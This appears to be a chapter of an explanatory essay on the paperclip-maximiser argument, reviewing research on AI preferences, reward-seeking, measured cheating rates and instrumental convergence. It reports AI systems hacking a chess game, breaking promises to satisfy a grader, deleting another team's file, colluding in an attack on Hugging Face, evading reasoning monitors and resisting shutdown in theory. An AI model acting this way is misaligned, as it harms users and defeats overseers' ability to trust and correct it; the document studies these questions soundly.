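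Some of these preferences were so strong that a model would typically choose its favourite kind of question over its least favourite 97% of the time. Models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear, and nearly all favoured questions resembling what they wrote about when left to themselves. The order of the options also strongly influenced several models, so the researchers had to correct for it. Even so, the study is better evidence than a questionnaire that these are stable tendencies in behaviour.

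It is less clear whether models will work to satisfy such preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes they had ranked highly in return for good work. The tasks included essays, translations and summaries of grant proposals, and a panel of AI judges scored the results without knowing what the models had been offered. The incentives had no reliable effect on quality. This shows that coherent choices in one setting need not predict behaviour in another. It doesn't prove that the models had no motivation, because they may have doubted that the rewards were real or already been writing as well as they could.

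Models can also rank options consistently but give inconsistent amounts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examines six models' estimates of how much a person would pay for flights, flats and hotels. If a model estimates that someone would pay $200 for one hotel and $150 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $50 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers showed large and persistent departures from this rule, and no single utility function could reproduce them. These were judgements about somebody else's preferences, so they don't contradict the studies of the models' own choices. But they suggest that an agent acting for a person may not be maximising any one estimate of what that person wants.

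### Runaway behaviour in long simulations

Some models have behaved rather like the paperclip machine over long periods, though not because they were good at maximising. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) placed two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple simulations lasting 100 steps, and ran each simulation ten times with each model. In one simulation, the model had to keep two quantities close to a target of 100 while random changes moved them up and down. At every step it could add to either quantity or do nothing, and it could see its past actions and the resulting rewards and penalties.

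Both models often managed well at first and then began pushing one quantity far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini settled into adding 5 more units to B nearly every time it added any:

| Step | Added to B | B compared with its target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 below |
| 12 | 5 | 33 above |
| 31 | 15 | 309 above |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 above |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 above |

In another simulation, the models could divide up to 10 units per step between two totals and were penalised for letting the totals become unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the first total from step 11 to the end, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about balance improved performance but did not prevent such failures. Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to keep near its target.

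A real maximiser would not have done this. At step 99 of the run in the table, GPT-4o mini gained 325 points for what it added and lost about 110,000 for being so far above the target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose acknowledge that the models could not exploit these objectives, because the behaviour with the best rewards was also what the designers wanted. One explanation they suggest is that the models were imitating their own earlier actions. A language model that has just written 15, 20 and 25 may continue with 30, whatever the penalty.

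The study is also small. Both models were weak even for 2025, and the researchers identified the failures by reading the logs and did not report how often they happened. Some runs went well throughout. A summary of the work, *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, describes the failures as randomly triggered but says models usually do not recover once one begins.

Error-incoherence handles that combination poorly because it compares separate attempts. Suppose a system controls ten quantities, and in each run it picks one at random and pushes it 1,000 units too high. Each quantity is 100 units too high on average, so its squared bias is 10,000. Its average squared error is 100,000, so 90% of the error counts as variance. By this measure the system looks like a hot mess, even though it pursues a single extreme outcome in each run.

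Johnston doubted that a system could choose its objective at random and still pursue it competently. It would need to remember its choice, and if it lost that information, it might choose a different objective the next day. The models in *BioBlue* could see a complete record of their earlier actions at every step, as many agents can during a long task. This record kept some of them on the same course for dozens of steps without making them competent.

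## Whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on

In the early texts, a machine pursues whatever objective its makers gave it. Developers of modern AI systems usually train them rather than give them an objective in that sense, and a trained system may pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the kind of training that matters most here. Suppose developers want a language model to write good software. The model attempts a programming task several times, and a program called a grader runs tests on each attempt and scores it 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely, and repeats this over many tasks. The algorithm uses the score to calculate these adjustments, but nobody writes "get a high score" into the model,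 and the model need never see the score.

The developers know the objective exactly, because they wrote the tests. They don't know what the model has learned to aim for. It might value working code, passing tests or high scores, or it might just have a large collection of habits. On ordinary tasks all of these produce much the same code, so training can't tell them apart. The differences appear only when something unusual happens:

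| What the model has learned | A faulty test rejects correct code | The model learns that the grader now scores only layout |
|---|---|---|
| To value working code | Keeps the code and reports the fault | Writes working code as before |
| To value passing tests | Changes the code to satisfy the test | Writes code that passes tests as before |
| To value high scores | Changes the code to satisfy the test | Perfects the layout |
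| A collection of habits | Does what worked on similar tasks | Probably carries on as before |

Similar confusions occur in much simpler systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put agents through more than 100 training sequences, observed them in over 250 new environments, and found that salient features influenced what the agents went on to pursue.

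### Does training make a system want reward?

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a system by strengthening whatever thinking led up to it, and that it is a mistake to treat reward as the system's goal. People, for example, come to love their friends and hobbies long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Textbooks make reward sound like the learner's goal because they describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward.

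Turner imagined an agent whose trainers reward it for eating pizza. If it seeks reward for its own sake, it should prefer getting the reward without the pizza to eating the pizza without the reward. He doubted that ordinary training would produce an agent that seeks reward in this way, partly because a system has no concept of reward early in training. Training can't strengthen thoughts the system never has, and by the time it learns what reward is, it may already have other goals. If Turner is right, we should not expect by default a machine like Yudkowsky's, which fills the solar system with stored reward totals.

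Richard Ngo replied that he had once changed his mind in a similar way. But he thought Turner had stated the conclusion far too strongly and that fewer researchers were making the mistake than Turner supposed. Another reader suggested distinguishing the training algorithm, which optimises reward because its designers built it to, from the trained system, which may be optimising something else or nothing in particular. A harsher critic said that Turner's argument covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and that language models cheat on tests because they optimise reward.

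Turner answered that cheating is poor evidence of wanting reward. A model that writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem may pass the tests without thinking about reward at all. Even a model that writes "to get a higher reward" might mean only that it wants to do well, or might be repeating what it has read about AIs. He also cited an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead a model, step by step, into rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

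Turner has since withdrawn his argument about early training. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward and about AIs that seek it, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will seek reward for its own sake, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce this.

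Much of this dispute is about motives, but a model can exploit its objective without the motive Turner doubts, for example through a habit of writing code that detects the tests. The motive still affects what the model will do when its circumstances change, so researchers have tried to measure it.

### What the paperclip story was about

Yudkowsky now presents the paperclip story as a warning about goals that a machine acquires on its own. According to a historical note in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, he has said that the machine's makers gave it a goal other than making paperclips, and that processes inside it then produced one that looks arbitrary to people. The newer name refers to tiny molecular squiggles, which nobody would ask a machine to make.

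The early texts mostly support the reading Yudkowsky now rejects. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, the programmers make a mistake in designing the goal, and in Yudkowsky's 2001 story, they make a mathematical proof the top goal. The older part of the LessWrong entry still concludes that a safe AI must be "programmed explicitly with human values" or with the ability to infer them. However, in Yudkowsky's 2004 smile example, the machine acquires its goal through training, and his later dispute with Hibbard was about a machine that learns the wrong concept from good examples. So he was worried about acquired goals early on, but the published examples involve smiles rather than paperclips.

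If a system's makers wrote the wrong objective, they can try to write a better one. But if training gives the system a goal that differs from the objective, they need another remedy, because they could reward exactly the right behaviour and still get a system that pursues something else.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this claim central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), phrasing it as "you don't get what you train for". Their main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, which led to a taste for sweet things. This worked well while sweet things contained calories, but then people invented sucralose, which tastes very sweet and provides practically none. They expect an AI's goals to be related to its training in a similarly tangled way, and the mismatch between the two to become obvious once the AI has options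 it never had in training. They also think hardly any of the goals it might acquire would be best achieved in a world with people in it.

Training a model is a much more controlled process than evolution, though. Developers choose the training tasks, examine the results and train again, whereas evolution could not correct a human weakness for sucralose before sucralose existed. Developers also start with a model that has learned from human writing.

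Some defenders of Yudkowsky's view argue that training is unlikely to produce the intended goal because a vast number of goals would fit any given training. Critics reply that training does not choose among these goals at random. Countless curves pass through ten points on a straight line, but most methods of fitting a curve to those points give something close to the line. The argument therefore needs separate evidence that training favours bad goals, because the number of possible goals does not show which ones training favours.

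Some evidence suggests that training can spread good behaviour as well as bad. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits, using realistic scenarios, improved a model's behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered. The improvements persisted when testers put the model under pressure. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the book's claim, that an AI's goals bear almost no predictable relation to its training. They are weaker evidence about the model's motives, because a model that had learned to please graders might also do well on benchmarks.

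### Why an acquired goal might be extreme

An acquired goal could differ from the intended one and still be fairly harmless. In 2024 Ngo set out a case, which he did not endorse, for expecting something much worse. He was trying to put Yudkowsky's view into terms that made sense to him.

The argument's first premise is that intelligence involves compression, as when Newton replaced astronomers' long tables of planetary positions with a few laws. If a more intelligent AI compresses its goals as well as its beliefs, many particular likes and dislikes may give way to a few simple principles. The second premise is that the simplest goals resemble wanting as many copies as possible of some small pattern, or "squiggle", since specifying such a goal takes only a description of the pattern and an instruction to make more. Together, the premises suggest that very intelligent AIs will tend towards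 filling the universe with squiggles.

People sometimes reduce their values to a single one. Someone might start with many moral intuitions, decide that only pleasure matters, and conclude that the ideal universe consists entirely of whatever produces the most pleasure per gram. But most intelligent people don't reach that conclusion.

The link between intelligence and compression may also fail in highly intelligent systems, because a system with enormous memory gains little from compressing its goals to save a few megabytes. One reader doubted the second premise, arguing that a sophisticated AI might care about algorithms or mathematical structures rather than physical shapes. Such an AI would be no better for people, since it would fill the universe with computers rather than squiggles.

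A more serious difficulty is that compressing a goal need not change it. A compressed file can reproduce a novel word for word, while a one-page summary loses most of it. By Bostrom's reasoning about fixed goals, an AI that already cared about many things would want to keep them all, so it would have a reason to avoid compression that discarded any of them. Ngo's argument is therefore more plausible early in training, while the system's goals are still forming and it has little to protect.

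At that stage, however, the goal must also lead to high scores. A system that wanted squiggles would score well only if it worked out that cooperating now would help it make squiggles later. According to *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, such a system needs extra reasoning to check whether high scores still serve its long-term goal. Training never makes use of that check, so it might disappear, leaving a system that wants whatever training selects for, such as reward. If this is right, a single-minded AI is more likely to want high scores than squiggles.

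### Testing what o3 had learned

Højmark and colleagues tried to measure whether training increases reward-seeking, which they define as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition applies whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' wishes as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore created a conflict between the two. They trained two copies of the same model, each on roughly 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then received the same programming tasks. If they followed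 the grader, they would use different quotation marks, each using the kind its documents said the grader rewarded.

The documents needed to state both parties' preferences. In an earlier attempt, they stated only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a long training run that developed its abilities and included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each version, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the others. When two parties other than the grader disagreed, the results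 changed comparatively little during training, so later versions were probably not just better at absorbing documents.

Quotation marks hardly matter, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool it needs to finish its work. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions of the model broke this promise.

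| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one example, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would still fail it if it honestly admitted that it could not finish, so it made the promise and then used the tool. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model had an incentive to falsify a regulatory report.

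Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood had trained on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of writing loops from 33 percentage points to 86. In another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something more general than those methods.

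These are the best measurements so far of how reinforcement learning affects a model's motives, but they come mostly from short coding tasks, and the evidence of change over time comes from a single training run. The increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The late version also did not meet Turner's condition for seeking reward for its own sake. It broke promises in order to complete a task it believed the grader would reward, but it did not try to take control of the reward.

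*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a LessWrong post by vigji (2026), reports a test of the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous, because they had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method became reliable.

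### When reward-seeking should spread

Training tends to make a trait more common if attempts that show it score better than attempts that don't, even if the trait did not cause the better scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very small model. The reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, but some actions also had an irrelevant trait. The trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and rarer when it was correlated with low quality.

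In a simple model, the speed at which a trait spreads is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (average score with the trait − average score without it),

where p is the share of attempts that show the trait. Suppose that attempts in which a model thinks about its grader pass 60% of the time, and the others pass 50% of the time. If only 1% of attempts include such thinking, it spreads slowly. At 50% it spreads about 25 times as fast, and it slows down again as it becomes universal. If it never occurs at all, training can't strengthen it, as Turner argued.

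The difference in scores also changes during training, because the model improves at each approach with practice. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical sketch from earlier in 2026, compares thinking about the grader with learning tricks for particular tasks. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts in training. If they are all on one kind of task, the model gets so much practice at that task's tricks that it may stop gaining anything by thinking about the grader. If they are spread over 100 kinds of task, the model gets only about ten attempts' worth of practice at each set of tricks, but it can get better at thinking about the grader on all 1,000. *Physics of RL* therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail over task-specific tricks, and that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety this takes.

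*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it on different models and training pipelines. They argue that such measurements offer a common way to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

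If varied training does favour reward-seeking, as the sketch predicts, developers have a problem, because varying the training is also the usual way to correct a system that has learned the wrong goal. For example, if an agent runs to the right instead of collecting the coin, its trainers can move the coin around. This doesn't expose a reward-seeker, because it scores well wherever they put the coin.

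But strategies other than reward-seeking also work nearly everywhere. A reader of the earlier sketch gave the example of arithmetic, and trying to do what the user wants is another. The sketch assumes that thinking about the grader gives a higher score on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the alternatives. Thinking about the grader may add little if graders nearly always reward what users want, but it has a real advantage if they often reward something else. Better graders should therefore reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking as well as the opportunities to exploit grading errors.

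### A known objective or an unknown one

The difference between given and acquired goals weakens the original worry in one respect, because a system can be trained on a flawed objective without acquiring the flaw. A model trained on slightly faulty tests may still acquire the goal of writing working code, since working code passes most of them. That goal would be better than the one its developers specified, which was to pass the tests.

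The same difference makes the problem harder to detect. In the original story, somebody could in principle read the machine's goal before switching it on and notice that it covered only paperclips. Developers of a trained system can read the objective they used in training, but they have to infer the acquired goal from behaviour that several goals would explain equally well. The theorems about imperfect objectives also don't apply directly to such a system, because they describe what happens when something maximises a particular proxy, and nobody knows which proxy the system is maximising, or whether it is maximising one at all.

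So far, the evidence does not suggest that training produces goals as arbitrary as squiggles. The late version of o3 had moved towards pursuing whatever it believed its grader would reward, which is closely connected with its training. For a model like that, the objective is again one that people chose, so Bostrom's original concern about mistakes in the objective applies with little change. The model would keep most of its promises while it believed its grader rewarded honesty, and its developers might see nothing wrong until it met a grader that rewarded something else.

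## How often current AI systems exploit their objectives

Premise 3 is that a capable enough system can find the options that an objective overrates and carry them out. AI systems have done this on a small scale for years. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The problem was obvious to anyone watching, because the boat kept crashing into other boats and catching fire, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

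A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind encountered the same problem with an objective learned from human judgments. They trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by showing people short videos of its attempts and asking which looked better. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

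*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their builders. In one, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations within a video game so that it would appear to have succeeded. Other surprises were welcome, such as a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016. The move was so unconventional that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win the game. Its objective was to win, which was exactly what its makers wanted, so a move that no human would have considered did them no harm.

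These accounts show that exploitation happens, but not how often, since nobody writes up the runs in which nothing odd occurred.

### When the task is impossible

In several of the clearest recent cases, the system could not succeed without cheating. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. o3 never won a game fairly, which made its cheating easy to spot.

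*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test in which a model had to find a hidden string of letters and numbers. Staff had misconfigured the test so that no model could find it. The model tried to cheat by reaching AISI's own systems through code it ran on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

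The most serious case also began with a cybersecurity test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

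METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal its answers. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they thought the scorer would reject any obtained improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. They were exploiting the objective they believed they had, much as the late version of o3 followed what it believed its grader rewarded.

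Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which you would not expect from a system that tries only to maximise its own score. However, some of them believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they may have thought they had little to lose. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the records, so the details are less certain than the general account.

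All three cases support premise 3, because the systems found options that their makers had not intended. Both o3 and the agents that attacked Hugging Face also carried them out. METR found that those agents together reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, so their number mattered as well as their individual ability.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Most tasks that people give to AI agents have an honest solution. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated.

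In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) counts an agent as cheating if it interferes with whatever scores its work, meets its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or oversteps the limits on what it may do. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It met the literal request by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

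| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences in this table may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. A low average can also hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would also score 0.8%.

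How often agents cheat in everyday use is harder to measure. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers public complaints about AI agents and has published 3,607 reports. An AI classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 17.2% as destructive actions. It rated 3.4% of all reports as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate a rate because the site has no count of the tasks that went well. They probably also miss the most successful cheating, because users never notice it.

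### Does exploitation rise with capability?

In Palisade's chess experiment, stronger models cheated more often than weaker ones on the same task, as we would expect if capability leads systems to exploit their objectives. OpenAI's o3 attempted to hack the game in 88% of its runs, compared with 36% of 123 runs for the earlier o1-preview.

AISI tested five more recent models and found no clear trend. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. If the runs were independent, the differences between these GPT models could easily be chance. The rates were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI concluded that a model's training, including its training to behave well, greatly affects cheating.

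The true rates may be higher, because AISI used an AI monitor that probably missed some attempts. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its review of past evaluations may also have undercounted cheating. NIST had people check every successful cheat it reported, but its tool for searching the records could have missed others.

In Gray Swan's results, newer models often cheat less. The cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0% and 19.5% for its Gemini 4 models.

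None of these comparisons isolates the effect of capability, because the models also differ in their training. The direction of the trend may also depend on whether a model needs to cheat. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, a preliminary study, examined GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro playing chess and noughts and crosses against a computer. The models cheated less when they had a workable alternative, and more as that alternative became less attractive.

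Greater capability could therefore make cheating more common on some tasks and less common on others. Suppose two agents are equally willing to cheat, but each cheats only when it can't complete the task honestly and has found a loophole. The figures below are invented and assume that finding a loophole is independent of being able to do the task.

| Agent | Can do an ordinary task honestly | Finds a loophole | Cheats on ordinary tasks | Cheats on impossible tasks |
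|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30% | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| Stronger | 90% | 80% | 8% | 80% |

The stronger agent cheats less than the weaker one on ordinary tasks, because it seldom needs to, but four times as often on impossible ones. This could help explain why cheating rose with capability in Palisade's unwinnable game and fell between some generations of models in Gray Swan's tests. Developers also train newer models not to cheat, so this can't be the whole explanation.

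A low rate of exploitation is weak evidence about a system's motives if the tasks are easy for it and scored only as a pass or a fail. An honest pass then scores the same as a dishonest one, so even a maximiser has little reason to cheat on a task it is sure it can do. A better test would use tasks that are too hard for the model, or objectives that keep rewarding a higher score, as the points in the game CoastRunners did.

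### From flattery to tampering

The kind of exploitation may change with capability even where the rate does not. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into four levels and argue that models move to higher levels as they become more capable. At the first level, a model pads its answers or flatters the user because such answers tend to score higher. At the second, it reaches an answer by a shortcut and makes up the reasoning. At the third, it may learn to exploit weaknesses in whatever is judging it. At the fourth, it tampers with the tests, tools or logs that its overseers rely on.

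Past examples roughly fit this pattern. The agent playing CoastRunners exploited the game's own rules, while o3 edited the file that stored the chessboard and the agents in the July incident attacked another company. But the four levels are a way to sort examples and don't come from an experiment that varied capability alone. Access also matters. The CoastRunners agent could only steer, so it could not have edited the scoring program however capable it was. Developers now routinely let agents write and run code, which gives the agents far more ways to interfere with a test.

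### Why the best models rarely cheat

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, two of the most capable public models, cheated in only 0.8% and 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, respectively. A hopeful interpretation is that such models can find loopholes but mostly choose not to use them. Premise 3 would then be true of them, but premise 4, that a capable system will choose by score, would usually be false.

Some of AISI's evidence supports this directly. AISI quotes reasoning in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview sometimes considered cheating and then decided against it, so a failure to notice loopholes can't fully explain the low rate. In other cases, the same models asked themselves whether an action would be cheating and took it anyway.

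MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents often cheat, and that they sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while mentioning it in their reasoning. It also cites Kunvar Thaman, who found that models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the reward-hacking episodes he studied. AISI, by contrast, found that models often cheated without reasoning about it. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

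On a less hopeful reading, the low rates mainly show that developers have trained their models to do well on tests of this kind. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't easily train on those exact tasks, though they can still train on similar ones. Developers should train models not to cheat, and doing so would solve much of the problem if the models then avoided cheating in every situation. But a model could learn to avoid known kinds of cheating and still use a loophole that nobody has thought of, as in Arbital's example of an AI that finds a new drug each time its programmers forbid one.

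The results are also harder to interpret if models can tell when they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, a safety report, that OpenAI released with the models in November 2026. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings are a reason to give extra scrutiny to Astra's good behaviour in tests, including its cheating rate, which was the lowest in Gray Swan's table.

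Suppose a model never cheats when it suspects a test but cheats 8% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, its measured rate will be 0.8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks that offer the same opportunities to cheat, it will cheat in 7.2% of them. There is no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves this way, but a measured rate of 0.8% can't rule it out.

Knowing about a test could also make a model cheat more. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a program would score them, so they wanted to find out how it worked. Testers could learn which effect is stronger by comparing a model's behaviour on the same tasks when it seems to suspect a test and when it doesn't, or by checking records of real use.

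Capability does not force a system to exploit its objective. Two models that can both write and run code may differ enormously in how often they cheat, and training seems to account for much of the difference. But the tests cover only the loopholes that testers thought to include, and a more capable model may find others. AISI warns that cheating could have worse consequences as models improve, even if its rate stays the same, because stronger models may find more damaging methods that are harder to detect.

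A rate per run can also miss how one agent's behaviour affects the rest. In the July incident, one agent set up the main message board, and within a few hours more than 50 others had found it and joined in. A test that runs each agent alone would count the first agent's behaviour as one bad run.

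## From an exploited objective to a catastrophe

Most of the exploits found so far did little lasting damage. OpenAI's boat went round in circles inside a game. When a robot only appeared to grasp an object, the researchers addressed the problem by adding visual cues. Examples like these, however many there are, don't establish premise 5, which is that a more capable system would exploit its objective catastrophically and that nobody could undo the result.

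Bostrom's argument from an exploited objective to a catastrophe has three steps. Nearly any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources, stay in operation and keep its goal unchanged. A system far ahead of everyone else could do all of this despite opposition. Any mistake in its objective would then be permanent, because nobody could switch the system off or rewrite the objective.

### Goals that serve other goals

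The first step comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, posted in 2007 and published in 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) makes the case for self-protection using a chess robot. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play while it is off, it should try to stop people from turning it off.

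In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Bostrom listed five that would help with almost any other goal: survival, keeping final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He credited Omohundro's pioneering work but disliked the word "drive", because people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with most of their other plans.

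Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust its promises. It might also have no use for more intelligence, like the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain once it has attached itself permanently to a rock.

Bostrom thought a system could keep finding uses for more resources. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use matter from elsewhere to build computers for better planning, or stronger defences. Once it could make probes that copy themselves, it would need to launch only one successful probe, so even a slight benefit might justify the effort. This reasoning applies to a system with no serious rivals. Bostrom noted that a latecomer might find nothing left to take, and that competition between several powerful systems raises strategic questions nobody fully understands.

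### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument infers too quickly that a system will do something because it would be useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Premise 5 depends on something like the third claim, but most of the arguments support only the first.

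Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no such reasons to hold back. The objection therefore depends on whether the systems people actually build will value other things too, and strongly enough to hold back.

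Thorstad expects they will. He argues that as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, there are fewer ways for their goals to go badly wrong. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

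This is weak evidence of what a model will do during a long task, as are GPT-4's sensible answers to ethical questions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could probably have explained why people shouldn't break into other companies' computers. But attacking a company to find out how a test works is very far from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that no known case of a badly learned goal comes close.

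### What the theorems show

Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the first step in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proved that in certain environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose an agent can shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle permanently in either of two states. If the three final states have different rewards, and every way of assigning those rewards is equally likely, shutting down is best only a third of the time.

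Thorstad objects that this argument depends too much on how we count states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same reasoning, most reward functions would favour Dreamland, so the danger would be easy to remove. If a sensible agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

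He also doubts that a real agent's values could easily have been rearranged. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 didn't end up with the numbers that way round just by luck. Training doesn't assign values to outcomes by shuffling them either.

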